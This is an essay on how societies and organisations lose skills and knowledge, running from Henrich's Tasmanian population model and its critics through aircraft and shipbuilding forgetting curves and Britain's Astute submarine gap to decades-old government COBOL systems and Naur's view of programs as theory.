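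Henrich conceded that learners cannot always find the most skilled person, but called the assumption that they do conservative, because skills decline more easily when learners choose less well. This is a good defence of the claim that skills can decline, but a weaker defence of the claim that population size matters. In the model, the whole benefit of a large population comes from the term β ln N, which depends on learners choosing well. If they choose teachers at random, that term disappears and the average loss does not depend on population size.

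*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which population size had no effect on skill if learners copied only their same-sex parent or only the most common behaviour. If learners copied people at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. The paper also cites field studies suggesting that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

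In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and seven co-authors answer that people commonly learn in two stages, first from their parents and then from someone better if they can find one. The Aka, Central African foragers, say they learned most skills from a parent, but young Aka men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters and to heal from prestigious shamans. The co-authors find a similar pattern in studies of several other small societies, although some of the studies do not establish why learners chose a particular teacher. The evidence favours their view, because population size matters even if only some copying is selective, and learners have most reason to seek out experts when a skill is hard.

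The 2004 article had already considered a population in which a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. This multiplies Δz by p, so skills change more slowly but the critical size stays the same. The calculation is optimistic because it implies that children copy their parents with no average loss of skill. If copying a parent loses as much skill as copying the best person, almost all the improvement has to come from those who copy the best. If only half of the learners do so, the population has to be roughly twice as large.

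Another gap in the argument is that the formula describes how well people perform one skill, while the claim about Tasmania is that people gave up complex tools for simpler ones. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that Henrich never modelled that switch. A badly made net may be a simpler net, and so easier to copy. In that case α would fall as the skill declined, and the decline might stop while people were still making useful nets. Vaesen and colleagues add that people can practise more, trade for what they need, or accept a smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues reply that some losses are all or nothing. A hunter who can no longer make bowstrings has no usable bow, and so has little reason to go on making arrows.

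### Whether the archaeology fits

The objections to the Tasmanian case are more damaging. Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and stone tools, which were harder to make, although Henrich had described their boats as crude rafts of limited use. If the model were right, Tasmanians should have lost the harder skills first.

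Climate may after all explain why the bone points disappeared, if people needed them mainly for clothing. Andersson and Read note that, with one exception, the points come from extremely cold periods. When the climate warmed after the last ice age, people needed less clothing, though they still wore simple skin cloaks in the colder months. Henrich and colleagues left a detailed answer to the Tasmanian objections for a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on this one case. That argument is fair, but Tasmania is still poor evidence for the theory.

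Researchers have also looked for a link between population size and tool complexity across many societies. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that considered population alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of going hungry. Only two found a link, one covering ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other covering 45 small-scale food-producing societies. Read later argued that the Oceania result depended heavily on Hawaii, where people farmed fish as well as catching them. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, similarly argued against explaining major changes in the Stone Age by population size.

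Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies counted only the local population, when the relevant number is everyone who shares knowledge, which can be far larger. Many of the groups in these studies lived in western North America, where neighbours traded widely, adopted one another's techniques and in some areas used the same shell money. The population figures were also unreliable. For the Northern Foothills Yokuts of California, one source gives 360 people and another gives 3,900. Errors of this size could hide a real effect. Henrich and colleagues also note that several of the negative studies reused much of the same data, so their results are not independent.

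This is a reasonable criticism, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If a small group has complex tools, a defender can always suggest that it had more contact with outsiders than anyone recorded. A good test needs a group that was both small and isolated. Andersson and Read give the example of the Inuit of Angmaksalik in eastern Greenland, about 400 people who made a harpoon with 36 parts. They were genetically distinct, which suggests that they had little contact with the Inuit further south.

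If we count learners as Henrich did for Tasmania, a group of 400 people has about 80. A group that small can sustain only skills with a ratio below about 5, while the Tasmanian explanation requires bone tools to have had a ratio above 7.3. It seems unlikely that a pointed bone was so much harder to copy than the harpoon. Andersson and Read say Henrich now accepts that the Inuit made complex equipment because their environment required it. They conclude that population size cannot be the main cause of technological complexity but may be one cause among several, which seems right. Henrich and colleagues also expect climate and economic need to matter, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much population size contributes.

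### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike archaeologists, can control how many people share knowledge. In an experiment that Derex and colleagues published in 2013, people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeatedly chose between drawing an arrowhead and drawing a fishing net. The net was complex but could earn a higher score, while the simple arrowhead was the safer choice. Before each attempt, participants could use the results of their group's previous round as a guide. Larger groups were more likely to retain the ability to draw the net, and to retain both skills.

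Andersson and Read doubt that this supports Henrich's explanation. A larger group is more likely to include someone who can still draw the net, even if nobody learns anything from anyone else. If each person has a one in five chance of retaining the skill, a group of 2 keeps it 36 per cent of the time and a group of 16 keeps it 97 per cent. Andersson and Read calculated that chance alone would have produced a stronger effect of group size than the experiment found. Performance was also worse in groups of 16 than in groups of 8. Derex and colleagues replied that they expect group size to matter mainly through this kind of chance. The choice between these explanations may make little difference to whether a skill survives, but the result does not confirm that there is a critical size of the kind Henrich calculated.

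In two experiments published in 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers each learner had. Each experiment ran for ten "generations", in which participants learned from the previous generation's work and then provided examples for the next. In one, beginners used image-editing software. Those with five teachers improved over the generations, while those with only one did not. The other experiment more closely resembled the problem of maintaining a skill, because its first generation had been trained to tie difficult knots. The skill declined faster when each learner had one teacher than when each had five. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers performed better than those with one.

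These results are strong evidence against relying on a single teacher. They are much weaker evidence that a field of 400 people is safer than a field of 40, because they compare only one teacher with five. A similar experiment by Kempe and Mesoudi found an advantage for groups of three over individuals. Caldwell and Millen found no such advantage when groups of one to three people made paper aeroplanes, perhaps because they are easy to copy.

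More teachers can even be a disadvantage. In a 2019 experiment by Fay and colleagues, improvements accumulated less in larger populations, although learners there had better examples available. A critic suggested that the larger groups would have done better if learners had known whom to copy, for instance by their prestige. *Reply to Martens* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) describes this explanation as plausible but untested. Learners evidently need a way to identify good examples as well as access to them.

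Outside the laboratory, the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique (*Linking Observed Learning Patterns to the Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, 2015). According to Henrich and colleagues, traditional weavers there do learn from skilled people other than their parents, and the learners' results followed a Gumbel distribution. Bell used these results to estimate α and β, and found that the skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. The technique had disappeared from Tonga after European contact, and its recovery began with a tattered museum specimen.

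### Forty experts and a large library

A modern technical field might have forty experts and a large library in a country of sixty million people. N is then 40, because almost no one else can teach the skill. The formula implies that the field can sustain only skills with a ratio below about 4.3, which means that at least one learner in about seventy would have to surpass the best teacher. Nobody has measured this rate for most modern trades, so we cannot use the formula to calculate a safe number of engineers.

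A count of forty experts may also misstate how many people learners can learn from. Experts abroad or in a neighbouring trade count if learners can watch them work and ask them questions, though secrecy prevents weapons designers from learning from many such experts. But forty experts at ten firms that never exchange staff or methods may be closer to ten separate groups of four than to one group of forty.

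Specialisation makes the comparison with foragers even harder. Vaesen and colleagues observe that when a society divides up its work, fewer people can teach each skill, but each specialist practises it much more. Henrich's formula has no separate term for practice, but full-time practice and formal training should make α smaller, so forty professionals may maintain a skill that would decline among forty occasional users.

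In the model, each generation learns only from living people, so the best practitioner's skill dies with them. If a library could preserve that skill completely, every later generation could copy the same master, and their average skill would stay one copying loss below the master's, even with very few learners. There would then be no critical population size. Real libraries preserve mainly explicit knowledge, so the model applies best to tacit knowledge. Surviving artefacts can also preserve some information, as the Tongan specimen did.

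Learners also need to know which practitioners are skilled. A telephone engineer's repair either restores the line or fails, so a trainee can soon see whose methods work. American weapons designers no longer have nuclear tests by which to compare their judgement. If their trainees cannot tell whose judgement is best, adding more designers brings little of the benefit that the model attributes to having more practitioners. Realistic tests of people's work may then preserve the skill better than recruitment.

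The model's assumption that N stays the same is probably the one that fails most often. In the model a learner replaces every practitioner who leaves, but a declining industry may hire nobody for twenty years. A few departures can then end a technique long before copying errors would have ruined it. If three people know a procedure and each has a one in five chance of leaving this year, the chance that all three leave is 1 in 125 if they decide independently. But people hired together tend to retire together, so the real risk can be much higher. Tasmania's bone tools took thousands of years to disappear, while the US government took less than two decades to lose most of the people who could make Fogbank. Economists have also modelled whether anyone still pays to train novices, which in a small modern field is likely to matter sooner than the slow decline Henrich described.

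## What happens when production stops: forgetting in aircraft, ships and submarines

Fogbank showed that a restart can go wrong, but one material from one plant is not enough to measure how fast experience fades. Aircraft and ships provide better evidence because their makers record the hours of labour that go into each one. If a factory has lost know-how, the next unit should take longer to build.

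### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads needed for each aircraft fell as a factory's total output rose. His estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 per cent learning curve", as Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, recounts. Each time total output doubles, the input per aircraft falls by 20 per cent. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Economists write this as

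L = A × E^(−b)

where L is the labour for one unit, A is the labour for the first unit, and E is experience, measured in units built. The exponent b sets how steeply labour falls, and a 20 per cent fall per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

The pattern is very well established, but its cause is less certain. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that only one of Wright's three explanations is unambiguously about an organisation learning. The other two would also fit ordinary economies of scale. This matters for production gaps because a factory usually restarts at a low rate. Its costs may be high because it is building few units, even if no knowledge has been lost.

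### When experience fades

The original learning curve gives an aircraft built fifteen years ago the same weight as one built last month. Organisational forgetting is the decay of an organisation's production experience over time, seen as rising cost or falling quality. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple added it to the model by letting a fixed share of experience disappear each month:

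E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Experience this month is a fraction δ of last month's experience, plus q, the number of units built last month. If δ is 1, no experience is lost and the formula gives the original learning curve.

Suppose δ, the share of experience kept each month, is 0.95 and unit cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. A factory that stops for a year keeps 0.95^12, or 54 per cent, of its experience. When it restarts, its unit cost is 0.54^(−0.32) times the old one, or about 22 per cent higher. After a three-year stop, it has 16 per cent of its experience left and its unit cost is about 81 per cent higher. Cost rises more slowly than experience falls because losing half the experience undoes only one doubling, which raises unit cost by 25 per cent.

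If the factory had produced at a steady rate for years, stopped for one year and then resumed at the same rate, its unit cost a year after the restart would still be about 10 per cent above the old level.

Even a factory that never closes eventually stops improving, because it comes to forget as much each month as it learns. At two units a month and a δ of 0.95, experience levels off at 40 units, no matter how many the factory has built. If the factory then closed, its experience would fall below one unit after about six years, and by the formula it would do worse than a firm building its first unit. That is implausible if the company still has its drawings and some of its staff, so the model is better suited to production gaps of a few years than of decades.

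### The Lockheed L-1011

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984. The plane competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in a volatile market, and Lockheed eventually abandoned it at a loss of several billion dollars. Yearly output varied between 4 and 42, which makes the L-1011 unusually useful for measuring forgetting. Researchers need uneven production to distinguish a 20 per cent learning rate without forgetting from a 25 per cent rate with some forgetting, because the two can look the same in the data when production is steady, as it is in most military programmes.

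Benkard obtained figures from Lockheed for the hours of direct labour that its Californian plants put into each of the first 238 aircraft. The hours fell along an ordinary learning curve until aircraft 112, in the fifth year, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose to a second peak at aircraft 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

Output had recovered by then, so the increase is hard to explain by a low production rate or by idle workers whom Lockheed kept on the payroll. A strike in late 1977 coincided with only the first few aircraft of the upturn. The standard learning curve leaves about 45 per cent of the variation in labour unexplained, compared with about 7 per cent for a version that allows for forgetting and for incomplete transfer of experience between models.

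Benkard estimates δ at 0.96 a month, so 61 per cent of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end. The estimated learning curve is also steeper than Wright's, with labour per aircraft falling by 35 to 40 per cent each time experience doubles. Based on both estimates, stopping production completely for a year would raise labour per aircraft by more than a third.

This is a high rate of loss for a company that stayed in business throughout. It happened partly because Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell, and firms often cannot rehire the people they lay off. Its union contract also let senior workers claim a better job when one fell vacant, and take a junior worker's job when the company made cuts. One vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs, and all of them then had to learn new work. Individual workers may also have lost skill, because a team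 could spend four weeks on a single assembly and some workers rarely repeated a given task.

Experience also carried over only partly to a new version of the plane. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500 on the same production line as the older models. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment and galley. Benkard estimates that only about 70 per cent of the experience gained on one version counted towards the other. The first -500 therefore needed about 25 per cent more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have. Presumably even less experience would carry over between two different aircraft programmes.

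A simpler explanation, that building two versions at once is inefficient, fits the figures almost as well. Benkard rejects it because labour hours started to rise before the -500 arrived, and the -500 itself became harder to build for about two years while the number of versions stayed the same. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on a few turning points in the history of one production line.

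The model also implies that slow production wastes experience, even if the line never stops. Benkard calculates that Lockheed would have needed an average of about 374,000 hours per aircraft if it had built a single version at 20 a year, and about 325,000 if it had built 40 a year for half as long.

### Smaller estimates from ships and strikes

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested their model on the Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. They found that experience disappeared extremely quickly. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by Hidalgo, a scholar of economic complexity, that puts their estimate at 15 to 25 per cent a month.

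Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting. The better data allowed Thompson to account for changes in what the yards were building. When a yard turns to a more difficult ship, the work takes more hours, and the increase looks like forgetting if all ships are treated alike. Hidalgo gives the revised rate as 3 to 6 per cent a month, but Thompson concludes that it "may well be zero".

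The table applies these rates to a one-year stop, assuming a 20 per cent learning curve in every case.

| Experience lost each month | Where the rate comes from | Experience left after a year | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Liberty ships, 1990 study, upper figure | 3% | 204% |
| 15% | Liberty ships, 1990 study, lower figure | 14% | 87% |
| 6% | Liberty ships, 2007 study, upper figure | 48% | 27% |
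| 4% | L-1011 airliner | 61% | 17% |
| 3% | Liberty ships, 2007 study, lower figure | 69% | 12% |
| 0% | Liberty ships, 2007 study, if nothing fades | 100% | none |

The 1990 forgetting rates imply that a year's pause would be almost as bad as starting again, but newer evidence gives good reason to discard them. The remaining estimates of how much a year's stop would add to the price still range from nothing to a quarter. The wartime records also come from busy yards, so they can show how much experience faded while people kept building ships, but they are weak evidence about a yard that stops work and lays off its workforce.

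Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski challenged Benkard's result more directly by comparing the production costs of the L-1011 and another airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, before and after strikes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the MD-80's costs as company economists in the 1980s, so they knew how the line ran. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports their finding that costs rose slightly around the time of each strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places on the line and so kept their knowledge of production.

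Strikes are a weaker test of forgetting than they seem, because most are short and strikers come back, whereas laid-off workers often do not. Benkard's estimates imply that even a complete three-month stop would add only about 8 per cent to the labour needed, so a small, temporary increase does not contradict them.

In the other half of the study, the three economists built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages, and the number of aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may demand that the manufacturer take parts from unfinished planes to repair the grounded ones. The model closely tracked the MD-80's costs, including their rise as the company increased production, without assuming any organisational forgetting. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski conclude in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*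 (2012) that studies which leave out such factors can overestimate the rate of forgetting.

The reanalysis of the L-1011 is less reliable than the work on the MD-80 because it lacked data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. But Benkard also had very little information about materials. Forgetting probably contributed to the L-1011's rising costs, because workers left and the rise lasted for years. The figure of 39 per cent a year is best treated as an upper estimate, since it may include the effects of delays that began with suppliers.

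### Where the knowledge sits

These disagreements about rates are partly about who or what holds a factory's knowledge. If Lockheed lost experience because it laid off some workers and moved the rest around, the knowledge was in the workers and their familiarity with particular jobs. The strike study suggests managers held enough of it to sustain a line through a short absence. If the Liberty yards lost almost no knowledge, it was probably in things that stayed put, such as the yard layout, the tools and the standard design. Where missing parts caused the trouble, the weakness was in other companies.

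David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, point out that a firm's total output and total hours do not show whether its experienced people have left or its current staff are out of practice. They studied ambulance companies in Mississippi, using records from 1991 to 2005 that linked each emergency to an individual paramedic. They found both effects, and staff turnover did twice as much harm as the decay of individual skill.

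The two kinds of loss may occur in different proportions in a shipyard. An ambulance company has to send whichever crew is near and free, whereas a yard can assign its few remaining experts to the work that needs them most. A yard can also write more down. David and Brachet argue that poor records make both kinds of loss worse, because existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories and new staff have nothing to consult.

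If managers, tools and suppliers can all make up for the loss of workers, a short interruption should usually do little harm. A long production gap, a period in which nobody designs or builds a complex product, is more dangerous because the managers and suppliers disperse too.

### The gap before the Astute submarines

Britain had such a gap in building nuclear submarines. In the three decades after its first, HMS Dreadnought, it built 26 of them, all but three at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England, where the yard employed more than 13,000 people in those years. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the Ministry of Defence by the American research organisation RAND, describes what happened next. It draws on earlier reports and on interviews with ministry and shipyard staff.

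In the 1980s the ministry was planning an ambitious new attack submarine to counter Soviet ones. When the Cold War ended, it dropped that plan and began studying a cheaper update of the existing Trafalgar class, which became the Astute. RAND estimates that the change in effect delayed the start of a new design by a decade. Meanwhile, Barrow was finishing its last order, the four Vanguard-class submarines that carry Britain's Trident nuclear missiles.

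The yard laid the keel of the last Vanguard boat in February 1993 and that of the first Astute in January 2001, eight years later, but the gap differed by trade. Almost twenty years had passed since the design of the Vanguard class. When the first Astute was ready for testing, the yard had not tested a new nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for almost seventeen.

Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The yard took orders for an oil supply ship and amphibious ships, which kept some people employed. But these ships were much simpler than submarines, and they occupied designers whom the Astute programme needed.

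Suppliers also left the industry when orders stopped, which made most of the equipment from earlier classes unavailable. The ministry had expected to reuse much of it, so that only four of the submarine's 13 major systems would need a new design. In the end, ten were new or heavily modified, although some of that was due to new requirements and a larger hull.

The damage to the supply base was not permanent. An earlier RAND study, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (2005), found that among suppliers of non-nuclear equipment, the Barrow yard had replaced the firms that had gone or had alternatives to them, and no irreplaceable firm was in danger of failing. But finding and approving new suppliers had taken time, which delayed the design.

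### What the yard could no longer do

The programme's most serious difficulty was producing detailed drawings. Draughtsmen had drawn earlier submarines in two dimensions and relied on full wooden mock-ups to see where the pipes and cables would go. For the Astute, the ministry and the contractor chose three-dimensional design software, expecting it to save labour. Few designers in Britain had used such software, and the version Barrow had for surface ships could not handle anything as densely packed as a nuclear submarine. Few of the drawings were complete when construction began.

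Shipyard workers had trouble with the new drawings. The old ones had contained little detail, and craftsmen had used their years of experience to decide how to build what they showed. The new ones specified the steps, so workers used to the old way had to learn to follow them, and designers had to adapt them to what the workforce needed. The old drawings had worked only because the people reading them already knew how to build a submarine. Keeping every drawing would not have preserved this tacit knowledge, the kind MacKenzie and Spinardi found among weapons workers.

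The Barrow yard had also lost much of its knowledge of how to organise the work and check its quality. Its methods had not changed while American yards improved theirs. No pipe was longer than two metres, because that was the longest a worker could carry down into the hull, so the submarine needed many welds.

Testing also went badly. When the requirements were set, nobody had worked out how to show that the finished boat met them. In September 2007, three months after the launch, an oil pump failed on two turbine generators, and metal rubbing against metal damaged the bearings. Engineers at first thought they would have to cut a hole in the hull to replace the machinery, but they found a way to repair it in place.

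Some of the missing expertise still existed at the Devonport dockyard in Plymouth, where staff refuelled and repaired the navy's nuclear submarines. RAND believes they could have prevented some of the problems with testing, but they worked for a different company, and Barrow did not bring them in.

The ministry had to go abroad for design help. In 2003 it arranged, through the American government, for assistance from General Dynamics Electric Boat, which builds submarines for the US Navy. About 100 of the company's designers and managers worked on the Astute, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the others in the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and helped to write a master schedule. They also taught the yard to stand sections of the hull on end and fit them out before joining them together. One Electric Boat employee eventually became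 director of the whole Astute project at Barrow.

Britain was fortunate that an ally had the skill and was willing to share it. When Britain cancelled its ambitious submarine design, the United States carried on with its own, the Seawolf, and then began another class. Electric Boat had already dealt with the difficulties of adapting design software to submarines. If both countries had stopped at the same time, the Astute's designers would have had to work out much more for themselves.

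### How much of the delay the gap caused

By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The ministry and BAE Systems, which by then owned the yard, renegotiated the contract the following year. The ministry added about £430 million, and BAE agreed to bear about £250 million of the overrun. In 2009 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, put the cost at £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, above the original contract price. It expected the first boat, HMS Astute, to be 57 months late. The navy commissioned her in August 2010.

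Lost skill was partly to blame for this, but so was a bad contract. The ministry wanted competition to lower the price and chose GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, over the experienced yard. RAND judges that the yard's more expensive bid was also more realistic. Negotiators then pushed GEC's price below the ministry's own estimate, partly by cutting the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million.

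GEC had bought the Barrow yard during the competition, but the two bidding teams had to stay apart until the ministry awarded the contract. When the yard's staff saw the terms, they realised that GEC had not understood how difficult the job would be, but by then it was too late to warn the company. The staff's ability to see the problem is strong evidence that Barrow still had people in 1997 who knew what building a submarine involved.

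Other faults would have done harm even if Barrow had never stopped building submarines:

- GEC put its design team at Farnborough, near London, away from the yard's own designers and engineers.
- The contract paid for quantities of installed pipe and cable, so workers fitted them before the design was finished and later had to rip some of them out.
- It contained about 13,000 technical requirements, some of which conflicted.
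- Nobody had a proper system for tracking progress, so managers did not know how late they were.

The ministry was poorly placed to notice because it had cut its oversight team at the yard from about 50 people during the Vanguard programme to four for the Astute, as part of a policy of handing responsibility to industry. The corps of naval engineers that had trained its experts had also stopped recruiting. This was also a loss of maintenance capacity, but the cause was a deliberate decision to save money. After 2003 the ministry rebuilt its team at Barrow to more than 30 people.

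The gap and the contract made each other's effects worse. A yard with plenty of experienced submarine designers might have coped with the new software, and a well-staffed ministry might have stopped construction until the drawings were ready. In 2005 RAND thought it would be difficult to separate the effect of the gap from the programme's other problems. By 2011 it called the gap a big contributor, but still gave no figure for its effect. Its evidence came largely from people in the ministry and the company, who had some reason to blame the end of the Cold War rather than their own management.

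The gap best explains the supplier losses, the shortage of submarine designers and the trouble with testing. It hardly explains the price, the payment terms or the split between Farnborough and Barrow. A new class would have been expensive even without a gap. Lockheed kept only about 70 per cent of its experience when it moved to a slightly different version of the same airliner, and the Astute differed from the Vanguard much more than those two versions differed from each other.

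RAND criticises the ministry and the company for failing to foresee what the gap would do and so allowing no time or money for rebuilding the industry. It does not argue that the ministry should have avoided the gap at any price. If they had planned for the rebuilding, some of the same spending would have appeared in the original budget and would not have counted as an overrun. The £1.35 billion overrun therefore measures how wrong the forecast was. The gap itself could have cost much less, though its cost is slightly harder to see if the original price already included some relearning. The overrun is therefore a poor guide to what Britain would have saved by keeping a small team of submarine designers at work through the 1990s.

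## Old computer systems that few people understand

An organisation can lose its understanding of a computer program even while using it every day. The United States Treasury processes taxes with two systems that were 59 and 51 years old in 2025, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). The Treasury keeps replacing the hardware that runs them, and none of it was more than a year old. The programmers are harder to replace because fewer and fewer people know the languages the systems are written in.

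These are legacy systems, old systems that people still rely on although their parts, programming language or experts are becoming scarce.

### How software outlives its maintainers

Software does not wear out, so a payroll program that worked in 1975 will give the same results today if it has a machine to run on. But the payroll changes when governments alter taxes, unions negotiate allowances or departments merge, and a programmer adds a rule to the program each time.

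Suppose that in 1983 a programmer added a line to pay the staff of office 47 a day early, because the only bank in their town closed on Fridays. The bank has since shut, but the line is still there. In 1998 another programmer used the list of people paid early to decide who should receive a certain tax form. A maintainer today can see from the code that the staff of office 47 are paid early, but not why. If the maintainer deleted the line, those staff would stop receiving the tax form. After fifty years a large system may contain thousands of rules like this.

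Good documentation would help, but programmers under pressure tend to change the program and put off updating the manual. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), which promotes the AI company's programming tool, describes old business systems whose documentation has fallen behind decades of changes and whose developers retired years ago.

Many of these systems use COBOL, the Common Business Oriented Language. *Can AI fix Wall Street's 'spaghetti code' crisis?* (Weiss, 2023) described how heavily Wall Street and the federal government still relied on the language, which was then 64 years old. Only a handful of universities teach COBOL, according to Anthropic. Federal agencies have had trouble finding people who know it and may have to pay them extra.

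Part of the problem is a shortage of COBOL programmers. A competent programmer can learn the language from textbooks and manuals if an employer pays for the time. But a programmer who knows COBOL will still not know, for example, why an agency's system pays one office early. The only people the agency can hire who already understand its system are former employees.

Budgets also favour the old system. A manager who keeps it pays a fairly predictable sum each year, while one who replaces it has to pay for two systems at once and takes the blame if the new one fails. American federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology and typically report that about 80 per cent of it goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes the upkeep of new systems, and nobody knows how much of it goes on old ones. The 11 systems that GAO considers most in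 need of modernisation cost about $754 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the $83 billion that the largest agencies planned to spend on upkeep in fiscal year 2025.

Replacing old systems is also slow to pay for itself. Congress created a fund in 2017 to help agencies modernise, and 24 of the fund's projects were expected to save about $756 million in total, but by December 2023 they had saved $14.8 million. Many of the projects were presumably unfinished, but a manager with an annual budget has little reason to wait years for savings.

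### Naur's argument that a program can die

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding rather than the program text. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a task well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

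A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and why the program handles it the way it does. The programmer can also see how best to change the program when the world changes. This depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture such resemblances, just as no rules can define what makes two faces alike.

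In Peter Naur's terms, a program is alive while it is controlled by a team that has its theory, meaning an understanding of how it works and why it was built that way. It dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, so people discover that it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody understands the program well enough to make it.

Naur drew on two cases from his own experience or that of people he knew. In the first, a group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. They had the full annotated text, a lengthy written discussion of the design, and access to the original group. In several major instances they still proposed additions that would have ruined the design, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used.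 The original group spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied on their memory and the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly had problems that the first group solved easily.

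Both cases resemble what MacKenzie and Spinardi heard from weapons designers, but they are anecdotes, and Naur identifies neither the firms nor the people. The compiler case is the better evidence because the newcomers were motivated and had unusually good records. It also shows that the harm can be gradual, since the compiler kept working after its developers left but got worse with each change.

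Naur concluded that re-establishing a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He qualified this by adding that new programmers would nearly always know something of the original team's theory, and that a revived theory might differ from the original. Newcomers may therefore still be able to build their own understanding that is good enough to work with.

Newcomers using AI seem to have made sense of old code in at least two cases. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes how the French AI company helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, an old scientific language, into the newer language C++. The program simulated underground reservoirs and had no central documentation and no set of tests. In the other case, Joe Allen, a developer who maintains an emulator of a 1975 Motorola computer, gave OpenAI's Codex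 the raw machine code of a Fortran compiler from that machine. Codex worked out the program's architecture and divided it into nine major subsystems, according to AI Productivity's *Developer Uses OpenAI Codex to Reverse Engineer a 1975 FORTRAN Compiler*.

These cases count against the strict version of Naur's claim, though Mistral was describing a service it sells and neither account shows how well the newcomers could modify the result. People could also learn about the purposes of both programs elsewhere, since textbooks explain how fluids move through rock and manuals define what a Fortran compiler has to do. A payroll or benefits system is harder to understand because many of its rules came from agreements and local circumstances that may not be recorded anywhere else. Naur's claim remains plausible for those rules, because nobody can work out from the program alone that, for example,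 a bank used to close on Fridays.

Naur advised against reviving dead programs. He thought a new team should discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, at no greater and possibly lower cost. This is good advice if somebody can still state the problem. If the old program contains the only complete record of the rules, a team that discards it will have to rediscover them from people's complaints about errors, such as wrong payments.

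### The oldest systems in the American government

In its 2025 review, GAO, the auditor that examined the Fogbank delays, asked 24 large federal agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernise. It received 69 names and scored each system on 16 attributes, including its age, programming language, running costs, security and support from suppliers. These 11 scored worst:

| Department or agency | What the system does | Age in years | Age of oldest hardware in years | Outdated language | Modernisation plan |
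|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Manages contracts | 60 | 2 | Yes | None |
| Treasury | Processes taxes | 59 | 1 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Health and Human Services | Supports clinical work and patient administration | 55 | 1 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Treasury | Processes taxes | 51 | 0.5 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Supports radiation monitoring | 51 | 16 | No | Complete |
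| Agriculture | Manages staff and payroll | 41 | No hardware of its own | Yes | Incomplete |
| Transportation | Manages aeronautical information | 31 | 16 | Yes | Incomplete |
| Commerce | Supports financial management | 30 | Unknown | No | Incomplete |
| Homeland Security | Manages biometric data | 30 | 13 | No | Complete |
| Energy | Supports human resources | 25 | 3 | Yes | None |
| Interior | Supports the operation of dams and power plants | 23 | 23 | Yes | Complete |

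The oldest systems tend to have new hardware. Defense, the Treasury and Health and Human Services have moved software from the 1960s and 1970s onto recent machines that suppliers still support. Their main difficulty is with old programming languages and the shortage of people who know them, so new machines would not help the Treasury's system much. The Interior Department's system is the youngest of the 11, but it still has hardware as old as the system, and suppliers no longer support any of that hardware. Training programmers would do little to fix this.

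Seven of the 11 have known security weaknesses that the agencies can fix only by modernising the systems. These weaknesses make the loss of knowledge more dangerous, because an attacker can force an agency to change a system it would rather leave alone.

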